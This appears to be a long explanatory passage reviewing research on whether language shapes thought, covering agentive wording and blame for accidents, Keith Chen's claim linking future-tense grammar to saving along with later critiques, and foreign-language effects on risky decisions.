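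These results make the restaurant a less likely explanation, but they don't show that the effect is weaker in Croatian. Each participant judged all 13 accidents and answered the same two kinds of question every time, so many probably realised what the study was about and thought harder. About one in six people who opened the questionnaire started answering but didn't finish. Posavec says that comparing the languages would require running the same 13 stories in English. The original effect may be partly specific to the story of Mrs. Smith and her napkin.

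The effect of wording on blame may also depend on who or what the sentence presents as responsible. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025), 122 students read about "Dr. A.I.", a chatbot whose advice had put people in hospital. They rated its responsibility at about 50 out of 100 whether the story presented it as an agent or as a tool. Only students with little experience of AI held it more responsible when the story presented it as an agent.

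### From wording to languages

All these experiments tested for wording effects, not for differences between languages. Even the replication compared Croatian readers of one Croatian report with Croatian readers of another. The results can support linguistic relativity only if speakers of some languages use agentive wording for accidents more often than speakers of others, and if this habit changes how they judge an accident that nobody has described to them.

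There is decent evidence that English speakers describe accidents agentively more often than Spanish or Japanese speakers do. In 2008 Fausey and Boroditsky showed students short videos of men popping balloons, spilling water or breaking pencils, sometimes on purpose and sometimes by accident, and asked what had happened. According to *Never mind the conclusions, what's the evidence?* (2010), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, students at Stanford described the accidents agentively 79 percent of the time, compared with 62.5 percent for Spanish speakers at the Universidad de Chile. A later comparison found a similar gap between English speakers (69 percent) and Japanese speakers (52 percent), although both groups used agentive wording for 97 percent of deliberate acts.

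Spanish and Japanese speakers also used agentive wording for at least half of the accidents. All three languages allow both kinds of sentence, and grammar doesn't force the choice, so this case doesn't fit the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's template and the habit may come from the culture. People who think it rude to dwell on others' mishaps might both look away and leave the culprit out of the sentence.

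The 2008 experiment tested whether people remembered which of two men had caused each event, before anyone had described the videos. For deliberate acts, the Stanford students were right 80 percent of the time and the Chilean students 79 percent. For accidents, the figures were 82 and 74 percent. Japanese speakers also matched English speakers on deliberate acts but remembered the men behind accidents less often (66 percent against 73). That last difference is statistically significant only when tested in the predicted direction alone.

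Language Log objected that these differences are small and are between universities as much as between languages, and that Stanford students may simply be more interested in liability for accidents. The near-equal scores for deliberate acts rule out a generally better memory, but not a greater interest in liability. Bilingual students at the University of California, Merced, could have helped separate the effects of language and university, because half of them did the experiment in English and half in Spanish. Those tested in English described accidents agentively more often than those tested in Spanish (73 percent against 63), but the difference was not statistically reliable, and the researchers did not report memory separately by language.

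Wording can affect this kind of memory. In a second experiment, 60 English speakers first listened to 24 sentences that were either agentive, such as "She burned the toast", or non-agentive, such as "The toast burned". Those who heard agentive sentences later identified the right man 78 percent of the time, compared with 71.5 percent for the others. Chilean students might forget the man for the same reason if they silently say "the balloon popped" to themselves, but no one has shown that they do.

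### Blame in two languages

Very little research tests the last step, whether a language's habits affect how its speakers assign blame. Langston, Tillman and Louwerse (2013), in *Attribution of responsibility by Spanish and English speakers*, recruited 45 native Spanish speakers and 40 native English speakers, mostly through churches around Nashville. Each read, in their own language, about a shop owner who claims $1,000 from a customer called Martin for a broken vase. The key sentence had four versions, ranging from one in which Martin broke the vase to one in which the vase broke. Spanish speakers rated Martin's responsibility at 4.56 on a 7-point scale, and English speakers rated it at 4.74. Neither language nor wording had a statistically reliable effect.

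Langston and colleagues then compared ratings of Martin's responsibility with ratings of the shop owner's. Among people who read that the vase "broke", Spanish speakers held Martin more responsible than English speakers did. The researchers had predicted this, arguing that Spanish speakers ordinarily use such non-agentive wording to report an accident that someone caused, so a reader assumes Martin did it. But only about ten people in each language read that version. The statistics for the main comparison also imply about 120 ratings of Martin, although only 85 people took part.

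The result is weak evidence, but the argument behind it is a serious problem for the inference from English. "The vase broke" may lower blame in English because an English speaker would normally have named the person. In a language where people usually leave the person out, doing so doesn't suggest that the person is less to blame, so Spanish speakers could use such sentences often without becoming more lenient. The same argument might help explain the small effect in Croatian, if Croatian shares the Spanish habit.

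Letting people describe an event in their own words tests the claim more closely than supplying the wording. *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?* reports that people who watched a damaging event and described it agentively made the person involved pay more. They were also more likely to use agentive wording if they thought the damage was intentional, so their judgment may have shaped their wording rather than the reverse. The planned second study would compare speakers of different languages, but the abstract gives no result for it.

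*Language Shapes Blame and Victimhood in Bilinguals' Autobiographical Memory* reports a study in which balanced Spanish-English bilinguals wrote about two accidents from their own lives in a randomly assigned language. Those writing in English were equally likely to recall accidents they had caused and accidents they had suffered, while those writing in Spanish more often recalled being the victim. Because of the random assignment, the two groups should not differ in upbringing, so this is better evidence than any comparison between Stanford and Chile. But writing in Spanish may have reminded people of different events, from home or childhood, in which they happened to be the victim. The participants were also judging different accidents, so the result doesn't show that anyone would judge the same accident differently in Spanish.

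Even if every step holds, the effect on blame should be small. A wholly agentive report raised Mrs. Smith's bill by $246 compared with a wholly non-agentive one. English and Spanish speakers differed by about 17 percentage points in how often they described accidents agentively. If people's own descriptions influenced them as strongly as the printed reports did, the two groups would differ by about 17 percent of $246, or $41, on a $1,500 bill. That is less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and a study would need roughly 2,000 people per language to have a good chance of detecting it.

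A language difference can have larger consequences when someone translates. Fausey and Boroditsky cite a case from Northern California, described by the linguist Luna Filipović, in which a Spanish-speaking suspect said of a woman *se me cayó*, roughly "to me it happened that she fell". The interpreter translated this as "I dropped her", the usual English phrasing. According to Posavec, the police officer took the English version as an admission of guilt.

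## Future tense and saving

An English speaker predicting rain has to mark the future, as in "It will rain tomorrow" or "It's going to rain tomorrow". A Dutch speaker can use the present tense and say *Morgen regent het*, literally "Tomorrow rains it". In *The Effect of Language on Economic Behavior*, the economist Keith Chen (2013) argued that this difference affects how much people save. He found that speakers of languages like Dutch save more, retire with more wealth, smoke less, practise safer sex and are less often obese than speakers of languages like English. If grammar is the cause, the structure of a language affects important decisions about money and health.

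### Distance and precision

Chen sorted languages by future-time reference (FTR), or how their speakers refer to the future. In strong-FTR languages, such as English, French and Russian, speakers have to use a future marker when making a prediction. In weak-FTR languages, such as Dutch, German, Finnish and Mandarin, they can use the present tense. The criterion is limited to predictions because even English speakers use the present for timetables ("The train leaves at seven tomorrow") and for some plans ("I'm away next weekend"). Chen classified 129 languages, according to *Not When But Whether* (Robertson and Roberts, 2023).

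He suggested two mechanisms. The first is that the future may come to feel further away to people who always mark it with a separate form than to people who talk about today and tomorrow in the same tense. A reward that feels further away seems less valuable, so they have less reason to save for it.

The other proposed mechanism is precision. People whose language makes them distinguish present from future may form more exact beliefs about when a reward will arrive. Chen showed mathematically that this should make them save less, because under standard discounting a reward gains more value by arriving early than it loses by arriving equally late. For example, a person with a discount rate of 20 percent a year values $1,000 due in exactly five years at about $402 today. If she instead thinks the money is equally likely to come after one year or nine, the average wait is still five years, but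 the prospect is worth about $514 to her, the average of $833 and $194. On this account, weak-FTR speakers save more because their beliefs about timing are less exact.

Both mechanisms predict the same savings, so savings data cannot show which one is correct. A researcher would have to ask speakers of different languages how far away a future date feels, and check whether their answers differ in average (distance) or in spread (precision).

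### Similar households in eight countries

Chen's main source was the World Values Survey, which has asked people in dozens of countries whether their family saved money in the past year and what language they speak at home. He also compared countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In the slides for a talk, *The Impact of Language on Economic Behavior*, he reported that between 1985 and 2010 the strong-FTR countries saved less than the weak-FTR ones, by an average of 4.75 percent of GDP.

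Countries differ in many ways besides language, so Chen's best evidence comes from comparing families within the same country. In *Whorfian Economics*, a 2012 guest post on Language Log, he described grouping families that matched on religion, income, country of birth, country of residence, age, sex, number of children and family structure. He then compared families in each group that spoke different languages at home. This left about 25,000 families in Belgium, Burkina Faso, Estonia, Ethiopia, Malaysia, Nigeria, Singapore and Switzerland. Weak-FTR speakers saved more in all eight countries, by a similar margin.

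According to the slides, weak-FTR speakers were 30 percent more likely to save in a given year and retired with 25 percent more in savings. They were also 20 to 24 percent less likely to smoke, 13 to 17 percent less likely to be obese and 21 percent more likely to use condoms. Only about a quarter of survey respondents said their family had saved, so a 30 percent increase means roughly seven more saving families in every hundred, which is still a very large effect for a verb form.

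Another possible explanation is that thrifty cultures happen to speak weak-FTR languages. Chen replied that families who called saving important did save more, but that the language difference was just as large after controlling for this. However, survey answers about thrift are a crude measure of culture. One reader of his post objected that communities that keep their own language within a country usually keep their own customs too, so matching families within a country does not rule out this explanation.

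The effects of language and culture are hard to separate, even among people who live under the same institutions. Leisibach and Schaltegger (2022), in *Mind Your Language*, used tax data from the Swiss canton of Bern, where a sharp language border divides German and French speakers under the same institutions. The German speakers saved more for retirement and were more likely to pursue continuing education. Chen's hypothesis predicts this because German is weak-FTR and French is strong-FTR. But Leisibach and Schaltegger treated language as a marker of culture and attributed the difference to culture, and this kind of comparison cannot rule out their explanation.

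### Doubts about the classification

Chen took his classification from a European research project called EUROTYP, particularly from work by the linguist Östen Dahl. Dahl replied in the comments under the guest post that he had described an area of northern Europe where speakers mark the future less systematically than elsewhere, but had never divided European languages into two classes, let alone the world's. "Strong-FTR language" was Chen's own term. Dahl also doubted some of the population figures. In his working paper, Chen put speakers of English, Hausa and Igbo at 70 percent of Nigeria's population, but Dahl thought the true share was no more than 30 percent.

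Other commenters said that Italian was in the wrong class, since Italians normally say *L'anno prossimo vado in Canada* ("Next year I go to Canada"). This sentence states a plan rather than a prediction, so it doesn't contradict Chen's criterion. But it does show that the classification depends heavily on which criterion is used.

Chen replied to such complaints that a crude classification should hide a real relationship rather than create one. Classes assigned by coin flip, for example, would not predict anything. This is true of random errors, but Dahl's "futureless" area is a single region whose inhabitants have a lot in common besides grammar, so a classification that partly tracks the region can easily reflect its wealth or habits.

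Changing how languages are classified can reverse the result. Robertson, Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Language and economic behaviour*, reviewed studies of environmental attitudes. Some used Chen's classes and found that weak-FTR speakers behave more responsibly towards the environment, which often means giving something up now for a benefit later. Another study classified languages by whether they mark the future with a verb ending, as French does in *il pleuvra* ("it will rain") and English does not. Speakers of languages with such endings were more likely to take climate change seriously and to support action against it.

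### Related languages and shared history

Chen's original analysis treated each language as an independent observation, but languages descend from common ancestors, and so do many of their speakers' customs. Statisticians call this Galton's problem. Suppose an ancient community happened to be thrifty and to speak a language without a future tense. Its descendants split into twenty peoples, each with its own language, and most kept both traits. A researcher today would count each of those peoples as separate evidence that the traits go together, although the coincidence happened only once. Neighbours who borrow both words and customs from each other inflate the count in the same way.

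Roberts, Winters and Chen tried to correct for it in *Future Tense and Economic Decisions* (2015). Keith Chen himself was the third author, and the other two expected the correlation to disappear. Several tests on the savings data gave mixed results.

| Test | Did the link between tense and saving survive? |
|---|---|
| Matching households on language family as well | Yes, in most versions |
| Comparing future tense with 192 other linguistic features | Yes; only two predicted saving better |
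| Drawing samples with one language from each family | Yes, in 99 percent of samples |
| Allowing for distance between languages, in ancestry and on the map | Yes |
| The same, but shuffling the data only within families | No, narrowly |
| Placing all the languages on one family tree | Yes, under most assumptions |
| Analysing each family's tree separately | No; in one family the trend was reversed |
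| Mixed effects model | No |

Roberts and colleagues put most weight on the mixed effects model. It uses individual people's answers instead of an average for each language. It also lets the typical rate of saving, and the strength of the link between tense and saving, vary by country, language family and region. In the data Chen had used, the estimated odds that a weak-FTR speaker had saved were about 1.5 times those of a strong-FTR speaker, but chance alone would produce a link this strong about one time in ten. When they added interviews from 2010 to 2014, the ratio fell to 1.3 (p = 0.28). The effects of employment, sex and trust in other people, by contrast, became stronger with the extra data. The new interviews included 1,747 Dutch speakers in the Netherlands, while none of the Dutch speakers in the earlier data had lived there.

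The correlation shrank as the data improved, which is a bad sign for the hypothesis. Still, the model's 95 percent range for the odds ratio runs from about 0.94 to 1.77, so it is compatible with no effect and with a larger effect than Chen's. The failure within language families is also weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it seems, because some families had as few as three languages in the data. Roberts and colleagues did not think they had disproved the hypothesis, and they recommended experiments rather than more large surveys.

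In *On Whorfian socioeconomics* (2022), the political scientist Thomas Pepinsky made a broader criticism. He ran 3,350 regressions on answers from 225,362 people, pairing linguistic features with attitudes such as national pride or the importance of leisure, without asking whether any pairing made sense. If no feature had any connection with any attitude, about one result in twenty should have been statistically significant, but two-thirds were. His earlier *The Language You Speak Predicts Your Beliefs, Values, and Behaviors* (2019), which reads as a parody, summarizes one such finding. It explains opposition to hiring immigrants by whether verbs come before or after their objects.

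Pepinsky argued that the usual statistics wrongly treat each person as a separate piece of evidence. Nearly all the survey's Hungarian speakers live in Hungary, so a thousand of them reveal little more about the effect of Hungarian grammar than a hundred would. When he invented linguistic features at random, most of them "predicted" people's answers under the standard method. A model with a separate baseline for each language made such mistakes only about as often as it should, and it still detected relationships that are almost certainly real, such as the one between having a job and saving.

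Pepinsky then applied this correction to Chen's data. In Chen's simplest comparison, across countries, weak-FTR speakers had about 2.2 times the odds of saving before the correction and 1.05 times after it. The odds ratio within countries fell less, from 1.39 to 1.25, and narrowly lost statistical significance, so a modest effect remains possible. Pepinsky warned against reading too much into which side of the significance threshold a result falls on.

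His results are compatible with the finding that only two of 192 other features predicted saving better than future tense does. Future tense predicts saving unusually well, so Chen's result is probably not just the kind of luck that comes from testing hundreds of features and reporting the best. But when inheritance ties most features to most attitudes, some feature has to rank near the top for saving, so a high rank doesn't show that the feature is a cause.

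### Changing the tense within one language

The most direct experiment keeps the language the same and changes only the tense. This is possible in Mandarin, where speakers can use or omit a word for "will" when they talk about a future event, and both versions sound natural. In a paper also titled *The effect of language on economic behavior*, the economists Josie Chen, He and Riyanto (2019) described delayed rewards with and without such a word. They found no support for Keith Chen's hypothesis.

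*The effects of language on patience* (Angerer, Glätzle-Rützler and colleagues, 2021) repeated the experiment in Austria. German also allows both tenses, and 332 participants chose between sooner and later payments, which were described at random in the present or the future tense. The tense made no detectable difference. Robertson and colleagues count at least eight independent experiments with the same result. In the exception they mention, the effect was the opposite of the predicted one, and Germans were more willing to pay for planting trees when the question was in the future tense.

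### Comparing language groups and switching languages

Other experiments compare people who speak different languages. In *The Effect of Language on Economic Behavior* (2015), Sutter, Angerer and colleagues tested primary school children in a bilingual city in northern Italy. German-speaking children were about 46 percent more likely than Italian-speaking children to wait for a larger reward. Children have no pensions or mortgages, so differences in what banks offer the two groups can hardly explain the gap, but differences in parents, schools and upbringing could. The study measures patience more directly than Chen's survey did, but it also can't separate the effect of language from these other influences.

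Assigning the language at random removes the difference in upbringing. According to Robertson and colleagues, Pérez and Tavits did this in 2017 with people in Estonia who spoke both Estonian (weak-FTR) and Russian (strong-FTR). Those interviewed in Estonian were more supportive of an imaginary "green tax". Pepinsky calls such an experiment a "bundled treatment", because Estonian and Russian differ in far more than the future tense. Russian has grammatical gender, for example, and Estonian does not. A question about a tax may also sound different in Estonian, the language of the state, than in Russian, the language of a minority. Pérez and Tavits also reported a supporting correlation in survey data from many countries, but Pepinsky found that it was no longer significant once he allowed for differences between countries and years.

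Ayres, Katz and Regev's 2023 experiment, which Robertson and colleagues call perhaps the strongest evidence to date, used 12 language pairs, each with one weak-FTR and one strong-FTR language. Bilinguals addressed in their weak-FTR language were more patient. With so many pairs, no peculiarity of Estonian or Russian can explain the result, but a trait shared by many weak-FTR languages still could. Chen's weak-FTR list includes German, Swedish, Finnish and Japanese, and some of these may act as cultural cues by reminding bilinguals of places with a reputation for thrift.

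The same participants also rated how far away future events felt. Those using a weak-FTR language gave more widely spread ratings, as the precision mechanism predicts. But on average they rated the future as more distant, which contradicts the distance mechanism. In earlier research, Robertson and colleagues had also found that Dutch speakers placed future outcomes further away than English speakers did.

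Changing the tense can thus have no effect even though changing the language does. An experiment on tense tests for a wording effect, and the participants in Austria presumably kept the habits of German speakers whichever version they read. Switching languages changes far more than the tense, so an effect in that kind of experiment shows that something about the languages matters but doesn't identify tense as the cause.

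Tense is probably not what matters. A defender of Chen could say that tense works through habit, and that addressing Estonian speakers in Estonian revives their habits. This is possible, but such a habit would have to respond quickly to the language of a question but not to the tense of the sentence on the page.

### What people who say "will" choose

Chen's hypothesis implies that people who use the future tense more are less patient. Until recently nobody had measured how individuals talk about the future and compared that with their choices. Robertson and colleagues did so in two studies, with native speakers of English and Dutch who answered online in their own language.

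They first gave each person about thirty short contexts, each followed by a sentence with an unfinished verb. For example, one context said it was no use trying to swim in the lake tomorrow, and the sentence was "The water {BE} cold". Participants completed each sentence in writing as they would say it to a close friend. The events ranged from later the same day to more than 25 years away. Some were plans and others predictions, and some contexts specified how sure the speaker was, for instance by giving rain a 50 percent chance.

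A computer program then sorted the answers, counting one as future tense only if it contained a marker such as "will" or "going to" and no other word expressing certainty or doubt. "It will possibly rain" did not count, because "possibly" changes what "will" conveys. Each person's score was the share of their answers that counted as future tense.

Next, the participants chose between a smaller amount of money now and £10 or €10 later. In Study 1 they made 84 choices, with delays from one day to two years. Study 2 had 64 choices, with delays from two weeks to four and a half months. The money was imaginary in Study 1, and apparently in Study 2 as well. To summarise each person's choices, the researchers used a formula slightly different from the yearly discount rate:

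value = A / (1 + kD)

Here A is the amount, D is the delay, and a higher k means less patience.

| | English, Study 1 | Dutch, Study 1 | English, Study 2 | Dutch, Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 113 | 122 | 301 | 305 |
| Answers in the future tense | 59% | 33% | 59% | 20% |
| Answers in the present tense | 6% | 40% | 7% | 55% |
| Correlation of future-tense use with discounting | −0.20 | 0.10 | −0.15 | −0.04 |

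English speakers used the future tense far more than Dutch speakers, so Chen's classification is right about these two languages. But the English speakers who used it most discounted future rewards less, not more. Of the English and Dutch correlations, only the two English ones are statistically significant.

The researchers then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's influence on another passes through a third. They multiplied the difference in future-tense use between the two languages by the strength of the link between future-tense use and discounting among English speakers. In Study 1, English speakers used the future tense 1.36 standard deviations more, and each standard deviation was associated with a 0.64 drop in the logarithm of k. The product, −0.87, means that the extra use of the future tense would cut k by more than half. In Study 2, it would cut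 k by about 40 percent. On Chen's account, k should have risen in both studies.

Overall, the English speakers were almost exactly as patient as the Dutch speakers in Study 1 and clearly less patient in Study 2. In Study 2, £10 due in a month was worth about £8.20 now to a typical English speaker, while €10 was worth about €9.10 to a typical Dutch speaker. Chen would have predicted that difference, but future-tense use can't explain it, because its effect was in the opposite direction. The difference may have nothing to do with language. The Dutch participants came from one survey company in 2018, and the English participants came from another in May 2020, during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic.

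The paper's subtitle says that using the future tense "causes" less discounting, which is too strong because nobody assigned people to say "will" more often. Confidence could explain the link instead, since confident people might both predict things without hedging and trust that a promised reward will come. The correlations are also small. In English, future-tense use accounts for only about 2 to 4 percent of the variation in discounting.

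### Certainty instead of time

Robertson and colleagues attribute their result to the meaning of "will". In their earlier research, people rated sentences with a future marker as about 70 to 80 percent certain, and sentences with weaker verbs such as "may" as about 30 to 40 percent certain. People discount rewards that are unlikely as well as rewards that are late. If saying "will" makes an event seem more certain, people who say it often should be more willing to wait.

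Dutch speakers can also use the plain present to talk about the future. *Morgen regent het* ("It rains tomorrow") sounds like a statement of fact, and a Dutch sentence with a future verb may sound less certain by comparison. That could be why future-tense use didn't predict patience in Dutch.

The same idea might explain Chen's correlation even if his own explanation is wrong. English speakers have to use some auxiliary when they make a prediction, but it doesn't have to be the future tense. They can also say "it may rain", "it might rain" or "it could rain". Robertson and colleagues had found earlier that English speakers use such low-certainty verbs more than Dutch speakers do. Perhaps strong-FTR languages lead their speakers to hedge more, which makes the future seem riskier and saving less attractive. Many of the choices in Chen's data involve risk as well as delay. For example, a smoker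 doesn't know whether or when she will become ill.

The way the program sorted answers fits this account, but it also limits what the studies can show about tense. A third of English speakers' answers were not in the future tense. Only 6 or 7 percent of all their answers were in the plain present, so most of that third presumably contained a word such as "might", "possibly" or "definitely". A high future-tense score in English therefore largely reflects how seldom a person adds such words. The two studies' results may mean that people who hedge less are more patient, but that would not show that grammar makes anyone hedge.

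### How much of the hypothesis survives

The future tense probably does not make people save less by making the future feel distant. Experiments that change the tense find no effect, weak-FTR speakers rate the future as further away rather than nearer, and English speakers who use the future tense more are more patient. The precision mechanism, in which a future verb makes the timing of a reward seem more exact, has slightly more support because of the spread of ratings in the 12-pair experiment. But if it were right, the future tense should also have made people less patient in the experiments that changed the tense, and it didn't.

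The broader claim that the language people are using can change their patience has better support, mainly from that same experiment. The survey correlation between grammar and saving adds little support, since shared history could explain the entire correlation. The certainty account is a reasonable guess about what else in a language might matter, but no one has tested it causally, and its evidence comes from two closely related languages.

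A causal test would have to keep the offer of money the same and vary how people talk about something else. Telling people that they "might" receive £10 next month, rather than that they "will", changes the offer and so gives them a good reason to take the money now. Researchers could instead ask half of a group of English speakers to spend a week writing forecasts of the weather and football results with "will", and the other half to write them with "might", then offer everyone the same choice between money now and money later.

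## Risky choices in a foreign language

Chen's hypothesis was about differences between grammars, whereas the foreign language effect concerns only whether a language is native or foreign. Research on it began with six experiments by psychologists at the University of Chicago. *The Foreign-Language Effect* (Keysar, Hayakawa and An, 2012) reported that the framing effect disappears in a foreign language and that people become more willing to take favourable bets. Later researchers have found similar effects in some tasks but not in others.

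### Framing in two languages

For each experiment, Keysar and colleagues recruited people who shared a native language and had learned the same foreign language, mostly in classrooms. They randomly assigned each person to do the task in one of the two languages, so the groups should not differ in upbringing.

In the first experiment, American students of Japanese read a version of the disease problem with 600,000 lives at stake. In English, 77 percent chose the sure option when it was described as saving lives, and 47 percent when it was described as deaths. In Japanese, about 40 percent chose it under either description, according to Medical Xpress (2012), a science news site. Two further experiments used a story about 600,000 jobs. The table gives the correlation between the description and the choice (φ), where 0 means framing had no effect. In samples like these, φ is close to the difference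 between the shares choosing the sure option under each description, so 0.32 corresponds to the 30-point difference in English.

| Native language | Foreign language | Participants | Framing effect, native | Framing effect, foreign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Japanese | 121 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Korean | English | 144 | 0.41 | −0.03 |
| English | French | 103 | 0.33 | −0.08 |

English speakers showed the framing effect in English, but Koreans answering in English did not. No feature of English grammar can explain both results, so the difference is not an effect of language structure and doesn't support claims like Chen's. According to *Foreign Language Effects on Judgment and Decision Making* (2026), a review of the field, researchers rule out grammar and cultural cues where they can by testing speakers of each language in the other, such as Spanish speakers in English and English speakers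 in Spanish.

People who understood little and guessed would also show no framing effect. To check, Keysar and colleagues gave 84 native English-speaking students the jobs problem in Spanish. About as many chose the sure option when it was described as a gain (75 percent) as when it was described as a loss (71 percent). In a third version, the sure option saved only 1,000 jobs and the gamble had a two-thirds chance of saving them all. Only 14 percent chose the sure option, so most participants had read the numbers. But noticing that 1,000 is a small number takes less Spanish than feeling the difference between "saved" and "lost". The experiment also had no English version for comparison, so it doesn't show how large the framing effect would have been in the students' native language.

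### Bets worth taking

The other two experiments tested loss aversion, the tendency to give a possible loss more weight than an equal gain. Keysar and colleagues offered 146 Korean students 18 imaginary bets, each with even odds and a positive expected value. In one, a student could lose 119,000 won or win 170,000 (about $119 and $170). The students accepted 67 percent of the bets in English and 57 percent in Korean. Language made a difference only when the stakes were large.

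In the last experiment, 54 American students received $15 in one-dollar bills. They could keep each dollar or bet it on a coin toss that paid $2.50 if they won. Each bet returned $1.25 on average, and a student who took all fifteen had about a 15 percent chance of finishing with less than $15. Students who did the task in Spanish took 71 percent of the bets, compared with 54 percent in English. This result is useful because the students kept the money, but the difference is only just statistically significant.

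Keysar and colleagues concluded that people follow the rules of rational choice more closely in a foreign language, but their bets can't establish this because all of them were favourable. Milczarski, Borkowska and Białek (2025) point out in *No evidence of risk aversion or foreign language effects* that a reckless person would accept every favourable bet, and so would someone who carefully calculated its value. To tell the two apart, an experiment has to include gambles that aren't worth taking, or that are worth exactly as much as the sure alternative.

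### Why a foreign language might matter

Keysar and colleagues found that people showed less bias in a foreign language, and they thought several causes probably contributed. The opposite effect was also plausible, because the effort of reading a foreign language could leave less attention for careful thought and so make people rely more on intuition. Keysar and colleagues argued that their results contradicted this possibility.

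The explanation they favoured is that people feel less emotion in a foreign language. People react less strongly to swear words, reprimands and expressions of love in a foreign language, as measured by their own ratings and by skin conductance. If the framing effect comes from the appeal of a sure gain and the dread of a sure loss, weaker feelings should reduce it. If this explanation is right, a foreign language should reduce only biases that emotion causes. The effect should also be smaller in people who learned the language early or use it at home, and larger in people whose emotional reactions weaken most.

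Another possible cause is that people deliberate more in a foreign language because reading it is harder and less automatic. If so, they should also do better on problems that involve no emotion, such as arithmetic puzzles with a tempting wrong answer.

Keysar and colleagues often described the effect as greater psychological distance. They used this mainly as a general term for weaker emotion and less automatic processing, so few predictions follow from it alone. A more specific version is that people form less vivid mental images in a foreign language. Less vivid images should affect choices in stories about dying patients, but hardly affect a choice between two sums of money.

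Janet Geipel and colleagues later suggested that people have less access to social norms in a foreign language. People usually learn what is acceptable through their native language, and memories are easier to retrieve in the language they were formed in. This explanation predicts changes in judgments about lying or harming someone, but gives no reason to expect a change in bets on a coin toss.

The evidence that people deliberate more in a foreign language is weak. Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2013), in *"Piensa" twice*, gave Spanish students the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of three puzzles with tempting wrong answers, and found no foreign language effect. A later study found none on similar puzzles or on a numeracy test.

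The evidence that weaker emotion explains the change in choices is mixed. People are sometimes less aroused when they use a foreign language, but according to *Why Should We Study the Foreign Language Effect*, a review of possible mechanisms, the drop in arousal mostly didn't predict the change in their decisions. The exception was a study of moral dilemmas, in which people who used less emotional vocabulary in the foreign language were also more likely to choose by outcomes. Miozzo and colleagues tested people proficient in both Italian and Venetian, a regional language of Italy. The two languages produced similar emotional responses but different choices on the disease problem, which weaker emotion can't easily explain.

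### Repeating the framing experiment

Costa and colleagues repeated the framing experiment with students in Barcelona and Haifa. They also wrote a version about a company that stood to lose 600,000 euros. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, people chose the sure option when it was described as a gain rather than a loss.

| Native and foreign language | Problem | Participants | Difference, native | Difference, foreign |
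|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, English | Disease | 247 | 34 | 17 |
| Arabic, Hebrew | Disease | 129 | 33 | 10 |
| Spanish, English | Company losses | 280 | 15 | 6 |

The framing effect was smaller in the foreign language all three times, but it didn't disappear. None of the three reductions is statistically reliable on its own. When the counts are combined, the effect falls from about 26 points to 11, which is borderline significant. The experimenters in Barcelona tested every student in a classroom in the same language, so the comparison there is partly between classrooms.

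The details don't quite match the Chicago results either. Using a foreign language barely changed the choices of Costa's participants when the sure option was described as a gain. They chose it more often when it was described as a loss, as one would expect if a foreign language made losses less frightening. Keysar's American students mostly changed when the sure option was described as saving lives, choosing it far less often in Japanese than in English. A smaller framing effect can therefore come from either more caution or less.

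Costa and colleagues also tested whether the effect extends to other inconsistencies. People are usually more willing to drive 20 minutes to save 5 euros on a 15-euro calculator than on a 125-euro one, although the saving is the same. In Spanish, 38 percent would make the trip for the cheap calculator and 10 percent for the expensive one, while in English the figures were 46 and 31 percent. In a second problem, a woman arrives at a theatre having lost either her tickets or the same amount in cash. People are more likely to expect her to buy tickets if she lost cash, and this difference was as large in English (20 percentage points) as in Spanish (19). Costa and colleagues tentatively attributed this result to the theatre problem being less emotional, because it was about somebody else.

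Two online studies from 2021 found no reduction in the framing effect when people used a foreign language. The first tested 207 native English speakers who had learned Spanish, 146 native Spanish speakers who had learned English, and 122 people who had spoken both from birth. Those who had learned a second language showed as large a framing effect in it as in their native one. The second study, which was preregistered, tested 503 native English speakers in English or Spanish and found a strong framing effect in both languages. Participants in both studies also rated political candidates whose records were described by their successes or their failures. The positive descriptions raised ratings, and using a foreign language didn't reduce this effect in either study.

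Careless answers are an unlikely explanation, because the participants in the second study did respond differently to a moral dilemma in Spanish. The age at which they began learning Spanish doesn't explain the difference from Keysar's results either, since they started at about 12 on average, as Keysar's Korean students had with English. The participants in the first study said their second language felt less emotional, yet framing influenced them as much in that language as in their first.

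The second study had about 125 people in each condition, so it would almost certainly have detected a complete disappearance of the framing effect. But a rough calculation suggests it would probably have missed a 15-point reduction like the one Costa and colleagues found. A foreign language may therefore weaken the framing effect, but the original claim that it eliminates the effect is probably wrong.

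### Averages across experiments

Circi and Russo's (2021) meta-analysis, *The foreign language effect on decision-making*, combined the results of 47 experiments, 38 on moral decisions and nine on risk. On average, people using a foreign language were less averse to risk and more willing to accept harm for a better overall outcome.

A larger meta-analysis in 2022 covered 91 experiments with 13,886 participants. The odds of an unbiased or outcome-based answer were 1.34 times as high in a foreign language as in a native one (95 percent confidence interval 1.1 to 1.6). If half of people gave such an answer in their native language, about 57 percent would in a foreign one. This is a small effect, a little under 0.2 standard deviations.

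That average is weak evidence about risky choices, because 79 percent of the experiments used moral dilemmas. The analysis included framing problems only when the options were described as losses, so it could not detect the main change in Keysar's first experiment, where using Japanese mostly affected choices between options described as gains.

The results also varied greatly between experiments, and about 73 percent of that variation reflected real differences instead of chance (this is the statistic I²). The researchers estimated that the odds ratio in a similar new experiment would lie between 0.29 and 6.11. This range implies that only about two in three similar experiments would have a true effect in the expected direction. The researchers expected the great majority of new studies to find the effect, because most of the range is above 1. But odds ratios for effects in the opposite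 direction all fall between 0 and 1, so a ratio of 0.29 is as strong an effect in that direction as a ratio of about 3.4 is in the expected one.

Published experiments may also be a biased selection, since journals have often preferred positive results. Egger's test, a standard check for such bias, found no significant sign of it. But the least precise studies reported the largest effects, and there were no imprecise studies with null or opposite results. This pattern can have other causes, including real differences between studies. The researchers included only peer-reviewed articles in English, so their average left out any unpublished studies that failed to find the effect.

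### Gambles, uncertainty and false causes

Much of the evidence on choices about money comes from a task with hardly any text. A participant receives, say, 100 euros and can either keep 40 for certain or take a gamble shown as a pie chart. The other condition describes the same sure option as losing 60. Korn, Heekeren and Oganian (2019), in *The framing effect in a monetary gambling task is robust*, gave this task to 442 German speakers who also knew English or French. Participants chose the sure option 57 percent of the time when it was described as keeping money and 38 percent when it was described as losing money. They responded more slowly in the foreign language, but the framing effect was the same in both languages. A laboratory study with 27 people, who could win real money, gave the same result.

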